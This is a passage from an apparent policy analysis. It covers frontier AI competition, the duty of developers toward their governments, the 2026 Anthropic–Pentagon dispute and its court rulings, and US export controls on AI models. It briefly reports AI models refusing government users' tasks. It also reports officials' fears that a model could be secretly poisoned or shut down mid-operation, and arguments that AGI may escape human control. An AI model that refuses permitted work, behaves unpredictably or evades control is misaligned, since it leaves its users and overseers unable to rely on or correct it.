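The rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and he notes that specialists disagree about them, but his reasoning is still useful. A single government could use a national project to undermine democracy at home, and other states would have good reason to fear it. If several elected governments had to agree, each would find the system harder to abuse, and all would have to debate it in public. Allies would also have bargaining power, since Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and Japanese companies make much of what goes into advanced chips.

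Belfield already ranked his proposal last on feasibility in September 2024, and feasibility now looks like a bigger problem. The US government has left Canada out of a chip coalition, so it is unlikely to give Canada a vote on frontier AI. The proposal would also take away much of a developer's choice about which side to take. In its later stages, the partnership would absorb the remaining private projects, so companies could still profit but could no longer choose a side separately.

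### Tegmark and the "suicide race"

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, thinks the entente would be a disaster for every country, including the US. He expects developers to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people, before anyone knows how to control it. He calls the competition to build it a suicide race rather than an arms race, because both sides would lose massively whoever finished first. If the West hurries, he argues, China will almost certainly hurry too, and both will neglect safety.

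Let *c* be the chance that people keep control of AGI, and *d* the chance that democracies lead if they do. The outcome Amodei wants, in which both happen, has probability *c* × *d*. Suppose that hurrying raises *d* from 0.5 to 0.9 but lowers *c* from 0.8 to 0.4. The product falls from 0.40 to 0.36, so hurrying would be a mistake even for someone who cared only about democracies coming out ahead. If *c* fell only to 0.6, the product would rise to 0.54 and hurrying would make sense. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that fear of Chinese dominance justifies a race only for someone who also believes that racing does little damage to human control.

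Tegmark thinks *c* is very low for anyone who scales up quickly, which makes *d* almost irrelevant. Anthropic counters that a long lead would raise *c*, because American developers would have time to be careful.

That answer depends on the leaders using the time. In Anthropic's better future, American laboratories are still releasing far more capable models in 2028 and the gap is still growing. A lead over China also doesn't reduce the competition between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In the Department of War's AI strategy (January 2026), Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, told his department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He was writing about military adoption rather than the training of AGI, but this is still a bad sign for anyone who expects the US to use its lead to proceed more cautiously.

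Tegmark instead proposes that each country adopt safety standards out of self-interest, as countries do for drugs and aircraft. Companies could sell "tool AI", which he defines as AI that people can control, but nobody could deploy AGI until its developer had given numerical guarantees of safety. His example is nuclear reactors, whose builders must show that the risk of a meltdown is below 0.0001 per cent a year. The US and China could later harmonise their rules and press other countries to follow.

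Self-interest leads to these standards only if a government agrees with Tegmark about *c*, which is the weak point of the argument. A government that thinks it can control AGI will think the race is worth winning, and if it suspects its rival thinks the same, it has a second reason to race. Amodei is sceptical about most international cooperation on AI, but he makes a possible exception for biological weapons, because even dictatorships don't want large bioterrorist attacks.

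Tegmark's argument does little to support neutrality, because he objects to the speed of AGI development. A company that raced to build AGI and then sold it to every state on equal terms would worry him as much as Anthropic does.

### When safety and winning become one argument

Another objection is that people who pursue both safety and national advantage end up sacrificing safety. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters argued that without the ban the US would lose the AI race to China, but it never became law. This argument helps companies avoid regulation, so they have a motive to exaggerate the race.

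Amodei can fairly say that he draws the opposite conclusion. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he calls for outside experts to test the most powerful models for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, as well as for AI research that could speed up those dangers. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed. These rules would slow his own company as well as its rivals. Abiri's charge is stronger against people who bring up China only when someone proposes a rule.

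But Beijing may not care whether Amodei is sincere. The Cairo Review essay on nationalising AI laboratories criticises Anthropic for fusing the claim that AI needs strict safety rules with the claim that it would be dangerous for China to lead. It predicts that the result may be more insecurity on both sides, with each government pulling its developers closer. A reasonable reply is that both claims may be true, and that keeping quiet about one of them would be a poor way to win trust.

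Outsiders can check whether a company means both. They can see whether it shares safety findings with Chinese laboratories when doing so brings it no commercial or national advantage, and whether it supports rules at home that reduce its lead.

Amodei wants coalition members to reject AI-powered repression, and he would put countries that stay outside at a growing disadvantage. The Chinese government could join only by giving up methods that, by his account, help it stay in power, so it may well prefer to keep racing. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has suggested a less demanding arrangement, in which the US would use its lead to create something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, possibly with China as a member. China would have to accept inspections but not become a democracy. The Cairo Review essay welcomes the idea because it would give the two governments somewhere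 to discuss dangerous capabilities before each decides that AI is safe only under its own control.

### Elected governments and the "no veto" argument

The duty argument would apply equally well to a company that made rifles, because it does not depend on AI being an extraordinary technology. An elected government answers to voters for how it defends the country, while a company's directors answer to shareholders, some of them foreign. A supplier that forbids uses the law allows is making defence policy without having been elected to do so. It may give advice and lobby for different laws, but it should not be able to veto lawful uses.

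Hegseth's strategy of 9 January 2026 turned much of this into a purchasing rule. The Department of War was to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and officials had 180 days to start putting "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. They also had to arrange for new models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. Hegseth defended these requirements mainly on grounds of speed and said little about democratic accountability. Defense One (2026) listed "responsible AI" and ethical considerations among the obstacles the strategy aimed to remove. The Cairo Review essay states the principle more directly, as a military customer's complaint against a vendor's "categorical veto" over lawful uses.

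*The Technological Republic* (2025), by Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska of the defence software company Palantir, argues that Silicon Valley owes its success to the United States, and that its engineers therefore have a moral obligation to help defend the country. On this view, citizens can keep debating whether a war is right, but the people they send to fight should still have good equipment.

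Anthropic accepts part of the premise. In *2028* it wrote that democratically elected governments should be responsible for the rules and norms of AI. A Pentagon official could fairly ask why that responsibility should not extend to Anthropic's terms of service.

"Veto" covers several different acts. Suppose the Pentagon wants a model from Larkfield, the invented Seattle developer. Larkfield could turn the contract down, and the Pentagon would buy from somebody else. It could offer the model but forbid two uses, and the Pentagon could accept or refuse those terms. Or it could sign a contract without limits and then cut off the service in the middle of an operation because its directors disliked the war. Cutting off the service would take a military decision away from the government, and soldiers might die as a result. The other two options leave the government free to act if it has another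 supplier.

In 2026, other companies accepted the terms that Anthropic refused, so the refusal could not stop the US military from using frontier AI. If one company ever had a model that no rival could match, its refusal would come much closer to a veto, and the duty argument would be stronger.

The same distinction limits what Hegseth's rule can justify. A buyer is entitled to decide what it will buy, and "any lawful use" is a reasonable condition for a customer to set, but that doesn't mean a company has a duty to sell. To establish that duty, one needs something like Karp and Zamiska's claim that the company is in debt to its country.

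### The same duty in Beijing

The duty argument, stated generally, is that a state decides how to defend itself and its companies should help. This argument isn't specific to the United States. Chinese laboratories hire engineers educated at Chinese schools and universities, so if success creates a debt to the country that made it possible, these companies are indebted to China.

Chinese officials already talk in these terms. The Cairo Review essay lists several of their phrases, including "coordinating development and security", which means planning for innovation and control together. "Self-reliant and controllable" means depending less on foreigners while keeping the state able to govern the most important systems. For military AI the phrase is "safe, reliable, controllable", and it leaves the final authority with the state. These principles require a private laboratory's work to fit the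 state's security plans, which is similar to what Karp and Zamiska ask of Silicon Valley. They don't require the state to own companies, and a 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private firms in the Chinese economy.

The duty argument has an awkward consequence for Americans who use it. Anthropic objects that Chinese companies find it hard to resist their government, but under the duty argument they shouldn't resist. An engineer in Hangzhou who adapts a model for the Chinese navy is doing the right thing, and so is an engineer in Seattle who helps the US Navy sink Chinese ships. This isn't absurd, since many people take a similar view of soldiers, but it means the duty argument gives no reason to want either side to win.

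A defender can avoid the symmetry by stressing the word "elected". A company then owes support to its government because voters chose it and can remove it, so Chinese developers have no such duty to Beijing. But this makes the duty depend on democracy rather than citizenship, which raises the questions of why an American company should put Washington ahead of Ottawa or Tokyo, and what happens to the duty if elections stop working. A developer's nationality can also be unclear. Google DeepMind is a London laboratory with an American owner, and if the British and American governments disagreed about a war, it would be hard to tell from the duty argument which of them its engineers should obey.

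The duty argument and the democratic argument lead to different conclusions about the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which an elected American government allowed. On the duty argument, the decision was the government's to make, and a company that disagrees can lobby but should otherwise go along. On the democratic argument, the sale may help the most dangerous autocracy catch up. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compared chip sales of this kind to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings. He is siding with democracy as he understands it, which can put him at odds with his own country's elected government.

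### When a democracy abuses its power

The harder case is a democracy that turns AI on its own people. Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second on his list of dangers, behind the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies. Democracies have safeguards against using their armies and intelligence agencies at home, but many depend on large numbers of people, some of whom will refuse an unlawful order, and AI needs few operators. He notes that the safeguards are already weakening in some democracies. He concludes that companies should arm democracies "carefully and within limits", and use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make democracies more like their autocratic enemies. He considers mass domestic surveillance and mass propaganda wholly illegitimate. He finds fully autonomous weapons harder to judge, since a country like Ukraine might need them.

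Supporters of the duty argument reply that democracies already have ways of dealing with abuse. Courts can strike down a programme, legislators can cut its funding and voters can replace the government. They add that a clause allowing "any lawful use" does not permit unlawful uses.

This reply works only if the law forbids the abuses that matter, and Amodei gives examples where it may not, because technology has changed faster than the law. He thinks the US government could probably record all public conversations, such as those on a street corner, without breaching the constitution. Nobody worried much about this before because no agency could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out what millions of people think of the government. Agencies can also already buy personal data that Americans have given to private companies, and analyse it in bulk.

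Suppose a US agency asks Larkfield to build a system that would combine purchased location records with recordings from public places and score every adult in Ohio for hostility to the president. Suppose the agency's lawyers also say, correctly, that no statute forbids it. Under the duty argument, Larkfield should build the system while it campaigns for a better law, but under the democratic argument it should refuse, because the reason for helping democracies was to prevent this kind of government.

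Refusal is the much better choice in a case that clear. Most cases will be less clear, and a company that claims the right to judge them can be wrong or self-interested. Amodei concedes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that nobody can safely entrust AI entirely to either governments or companies. He wants Congress to close the loophole for purchased data and ban the domestic use of autonomous weapons, and he suggests that courts or a legal review panel might hold an off switch for them. Public authorities would then set the limits, and a company would have less reason to write its own.

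Until such laws exist, a developer that supports democracies has to decide how far its support goes. Amodei's proposed coalition would require its members to reject AI-powered repression, but he does not explain how the other members could enforce this against the United States, which has most of the computing power and the leading American laboratories. Belfield's partnership would at least give other governments a say in how the shared system was used. Without such an arrangement, the only outside check on a home government's use of the model may be the company's willingness to lose the contract. The Cairo Review essay expects the state to tolerate that willingness less and less as the model becomes indispensable.

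## What happens when a developer refuses its government's military terms

In June 2018, after its staff protested against Project Maven, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It dropped the pledge in February 2025. OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted the phrase. By the end of that year, OpenAI was working with the weapons company Anduril on defences against drones. By July 2025 the Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The leading American developers had by then accepted military work and were arguing only about its terms.

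Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, also took on defence work. It began working with the German defence company Helsing in early 2025 and later signed a framework agreement with the French armed forces ministry.

The evidence on Chinese developers is harder to interpret. Chinese military procurement notices from 2025 mention DeepSeek's models, but DeepSeek publishes its weights, so an army unit can run them without asking the company. The notices show that parts of the army want the models, but they don't show that DeepSeek agreed to supply them. No leading Chinese developer is known to have publicly refused its own army, so nearly all the evidence about refusal comes from one American company.

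### What Anthropic already did for the Pentagon

Anthropic was an early and willing military supplier. The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest account of what followed. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work. Its counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months, then cleared it to support Top Secret projects.

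By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for Pentagon users allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude might identify a target, decide that the conditions for attacking it were met and launch the strike without a person involved.

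A company with these terms was not neutral, because it was helping one state's armed forces hack foreign networks and its surveillance clause protected only Americans. An analyst could have used Claude to sift through the messages of thousands of Pakistanis without breaking that clause.

The two limits were also only contractual. Anthropic could not see what Pentagon users typed into Claude, so it probably would not have found out if an officer had broken the terms. It had no technical means of enforcing them or of switching off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. This became important in court because the government's first justification for punishing Anthropic assumed the opposite.

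### From "all lawful uses" to a blacklist

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei then spent three months trading emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering.

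Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He thought Claude was not reliable enough in 2026 to run lethal weapons by itself, given the harm a mistake could do. A better model might remove that objection. On surveillance, Anthropic's concern was mainly that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do, and a better model would make that problem worse. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

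Michael later gave a less flattering account of the talks. He said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. A commander could reasonably object to that requirement. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond the two prohibitions.

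Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had plenty of other vendors who had never raised them. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security, and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies unless it accepted "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February.

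He also threatened that the department might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The 1950 law lets the president require companies to prioritise defence orders. The two threats are hard to believe together, since one implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the other that it is too valuable to do without. They are consistent as bargaining tactics, however, because both make refusal more damaging to Anthropic.

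Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. Amodei accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, and pointed out that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it asked for.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped Amazon from renting servers to Anthropic.

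Afterwards, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract to say "I think we are very close here". On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. Challenges under each law go to a different court, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington.

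| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert the system | Sabotage an IT product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate the product |
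| What the Pentagon may do | Exclude the supplier from sensitive national security systems | Refuse contracts with the supplier, and bar subcontracts that use it for the department's work |
| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none | Notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless the need is urgent |
| Court | Federal district court | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful (Judge Lin, 27 August 2026) | Lawful, by 2 to 1 (25 September 2026) |

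Both laws also require the secretary to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Neither law lets him order defence contractors to stop all business with a company, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Hegseth's order to do so had no statutory basis.

The two courts also disagreed early on about whether to block the bans while they considered the case. Lin did so on 26 March, but the Washington court refused on 8 April. The Washington judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

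#### Lin's ruling

Lin decided that the designation did not fit section 3252. Congress wrote the law to deal with hidden attacks, such as malicious code that a foreign intelligence service slips into a component. Anthropic had stated openly what it would not agree to, and being stubborn about a contract does not make a supplier an adversary.

The government's account of the danger also kept changing. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a battle. Anthropic showed that it had no access to installed models, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before using it. The government didn't dispute this, but argued that Anthropic might secretly poison some future version. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument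 was that it could no longer trust the company.

Lin thought the government's real motive was to punish Anthropic. The two limits had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude, and nobody in the government had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public. According to the memorandum, the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin therefore found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against protected speech. She also found that it had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond before the penalties took effect.

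But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she repeatedly confirmed that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. She did strike down the attempt to make others drop Anthropic too, along with the official label of adversary.

#### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Four weeks later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. He wrote that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed using Claude in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

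Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the court majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. In *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the majority thought the president and the secretary of war should decide how to balance that risk against others.

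Katsas also rejected the free speech claim. In his view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company would not accept an essential contract term, not because it had campaigned for AI regulation. He found that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair opportunity to contest the decision.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach".

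#### Which court had the better argument?

The rulings conflict less than they seemed to in the headlines. One law refers to "any person" and the other to "an adversary", and the first term covers an American company far more easily. Lin was also judging a government-wide ban and a boycott, which are hard to explain as purchasing decisions, while the D.C. Circuit had to consider only whether the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain.

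They do disagree on the facts, though, and Lin's account is more convincing. At least one of the government tasks Claude refused came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model. The Pentagon's version had different safeguards. As for the overseas operation, an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military was using Claude but took no action, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the bans that the company had no objection.

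The majority's worry about unpredictability is reasonable, but it applies equally to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, all of which can behave in ways their makers did not intend. At the May hearing Rao described AI as "a fundamental black box", and a commander has good reason to fear a model that might refuse an order. Signing an "all lawful uses" clause does little to reduce that risk, because the clause changes what the customer may ask for and has little effect on how the model responds.

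The outcome in Washington therefore depends heavily on how broadly one reads "otherwise manipulate". If training a model to refuse certain requests counts as manipulating it, almost every developer is a potential supply chain risk. The rest of the definition describes sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction, which supports Henderson's narrower reading. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

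On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, complaining that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government has separately appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

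### What the refusal cost

After the September ruling, Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon work, but Lin's decision still protected it from the wider bans. Civilian agencies could use Claude. Defence contractors' position was more complicated. In the San Francisco case, government lawyers had said that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even that the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system, as long as Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor. The law firm Wiley lists these assurances in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

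The designation can drive away cautious customers whom it doesn't legally cover. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. A contractor that earns most of its money from the Pentagon has little reason to risk that income over which chatbot it uses.

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers had told it they were worried about the bans. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had already replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its non-military work for the Food and Drug Administration.

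These were forecasts by a company seeking a court order, and Anthropic's business as a whole kept growing. The government cited an increase in the company's valuation and reports from April and June of rising revenue. In September Anthropic still maintained that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business and hurt its reputation ahead of a planned share sale, Reuters reported.

That growth is weak evidence that Anthropic could have survived the boycott, because Lin had blocked that part of Hegseth's order within a month. She gave the government's figures little weight because the company had grown while her injunction protected it. If the order had stood and companies had obeyed it, Anthropic might have lost cloud providers and large investors that also sell to the military.

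The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April, weeks after the designation, Amodei discussed possible collaboration on Mythos with senior White House officials. According to news reports that Lin cited, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying the model around the same time. The NSA's use of Mythos suggests that a developer with an exceptional model keeps some bargaining power even after its government blacklists it. It also means that Anthropic remained part of American intelligence work despite refusing two uses.

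### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei wrote that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the Pentagon had described was "safety theater", though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Google, Microsoft and others later accepted "any lawful purpose" terms.

The difference from Anthropic's terms matters where the law has gaps that worry Amodei, such as the bulk analysis of purchased data. Anthropic's terms would have prohibited such uses, while under an "any lawful purpose" clause the Pentagon's lawyers decide whether they are allowed, at least at first.

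The rivals' agreements also made it easier for the government to punish Anthropic, because replacements were available. If all four companies with $200 million agreements had insisted on the same two limits, Hegseth would have had to accept them, use weaker models or try to force a company to comply.

In 2026, a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, in their personal capacities. In San Francisco, 38 people from major AI companies warned that the bans would discourage experts from speaking openly about catastrophic misuse. Google's staff had pushed their own employer out of a contract in 2018, but this time employees supported a competitor while their employers kept the contracts it had lost.

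Anthropic's many other supporters included 149 former judges, retired senior officers and a group of Catholic theologians. The government won in the D.C. Circuit, although only one outside brief there supported it.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, had backed Anthropic in court. After the ruling, CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned of more uncertainty for contractors. A company negotiating with the Pentagon now has to consider that refusing a clause could lead to a security designation as well as a lost sale.

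It is normal for a supplier to restrict how customers use its product. Tech Policy Press's *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* accepts this, but objects when companies use their leverage to settle fundamental questions of privacy and national security. That objection, like the "no veto" argument, is mainly about who should set the limits, and it would not justify treating the company that set them as a saboteur.

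### If a developer refused all military work

Anthropic refused two uses and offered nearly everything else, so its case is only indirect evidence about a developer that wanted to be neutral. Larkfield, the fictional Seattle company, would be such a developer if it gave up its intelligence contract and declined military work from every state, including the United States.

A supply chain designation would hurt Larkfield less than it hurt Anthropic, because it would mostly bar the company from work it had already turned down. It would also be harder to justify, because the D.C. Circuit's reasoning concerned a model already built into the Pentagon's systems that might fail there. A company that had never supplied the Pentagon would pose that risk only if contractors had put its model into their own products.

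Larkfield would have more to fear from a boycott, because most of the companies that could rent it enough computing power also sell to the US military. The government has conceded that it cannot lawfully order these companies to drop a developer. But as Lin pointed out, the Pentagon could enforce such an order quietly by not renewing the contracts of companies that ignored it, and a company that lost a contract this way might never be able to prove why.

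The Defense Production Act could be a more direct threat. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use it, so neither court decided whether the government may force a developer to supply a model, or to supply it without limits. An order to deliver an existing model sooner would be fairly close to the law's ordinary purpose, but an order to retrain a model to do what its developer had trained it to refuse would go much further, and Larkfield would have a stronger case against it.

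How Larkfield refused might also matter. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic largely for arguing in public. If she was right, a company that quietly declined to bid might escape attention. The government insisted that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had said nothing. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after a very public protest, and the government did not blacklist it. That offers some reassurance, but the Pentagon depended much less on AI then, and Google went on selling other services to the government.

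Larkfield's chances would depend most on whether the Pentagon could get an equally good model elsewhere. Hegseth could do without Claude because other companies were willing to supply a replacement. If Larkfield's model were one of several good ones, the government might leave the company alone. If it were a year ahead of everyone else's, a complete refusal would matter much more, but the government would also have a much stronger motive to compel the company.

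Even if Larkfield successfully refused the military terms, Washington could still restrict which other customers the company served, as it did to Anthropic with the export order of June 2026.

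## Who decides which foreigners may use a model

American developers choose which countries to sell to, but the US government can narrow that choice. In June 2026 it did so without warning, restricting foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models for 18 days. It had used export controls on chips for years, but had never before enforced them against the use of an AI model.

### Eighteen days in June

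On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under the order, a developer may let the government examine a model with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the NSA uses classified tests to decide which models are powerful enough to qualify. The scheme is voluntary, and the order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Trump had postponed an earlier version because he didn't want to threaten the US lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*.

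A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as one model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had the stronger safeguards and was available to the public. Only a few partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity, could use Mythos 5. Glasswing partners had received an earlier preview in April, the month to which the law firm HSF Kramer mistakenly dates Mythos 5.

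At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US secretary of commerce. It required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). A foreign person is, roughly, a company from outside the US or someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered both a bank in Frankfurt and an Indian engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's offices.

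Americans could still lawfully use the models, but the order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Axios' *Scoop* reported that breaking the order would bring financial and civil penalties. Within hours Anthropic switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models running. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the recall of a product it had deployed to "hundreds of millions of people".

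In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed under the controls. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as reserving the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. A French engineer could therefore use the model at an approved American utility, but not at a French one.

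On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had tightened Fable 5's safeguards. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. Its foreign customers regained access partly because the company had agreed to work more closely with the US government.

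### The law behind the letter

The US uses the Export Administration Regulations to control exports of civilian items that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

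BIS usually publishes its controls, but it can also privately notify a single company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. BIS has often used such letters to stop American companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The procedure is quick because it involves few people. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic had neither gone through nor needed an interagency review, S&P Global (2026) reported.

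*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The first lets the government send an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. That is an odd basis for an order that also covered all Danes and Canadians. The second lets the government place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It fits better, but it leaves open whether a company exports anything by letting someone use a model.

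The "deemed export" rule covers foreign staff. It treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the US as an export to that person's country. Suppose Larkfield, the invented Seattle developer, employs an engineer from Lyon who can open the file containing its model weights. If the weights are controlled technology, letting her open the file is legally much the same as sending it to France.

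### Is an answer an export?

Ordinary customers never receive the weights, and BIS had long treated comparable online services as outside its powers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it held that foreigners' use of cloud software is not an export if they don't receive the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

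The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds more evidence against Lutnick's reading in BIS's own rules. BIS explained in 2016 that the mere possibility of access to technology does not count as releasing it. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, although an engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. Commerce could reply that distillation lets a rival reconstruct much of a model from its answers. But the possibility of recovering source code has never brought object code under the rule, so the essay calls Lutnick's reading "a considerable stretch".

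In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, is slightly less critical of the government. He thinks export law offered at least a plausible framework, but that much depends on what an order targets. The table applies his three possible targets to Larkfield, which keeps its weights in Oregon and a copy in Frankfurt.

| Target of the order | What would happen at Larkfield | How well export law fits |
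|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff could not handle them without a licence, and Larkfield would need one to send new weights to Frankfurt. Customers who only send prompts would notice nothing. | Well, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Certain outputs, such as working attack code | Larkfield would have to block those answers for foreigners, but could keep serving them otherwise. | Arguably, if the answers are information that someone needs to build or use controlled cyber tools |
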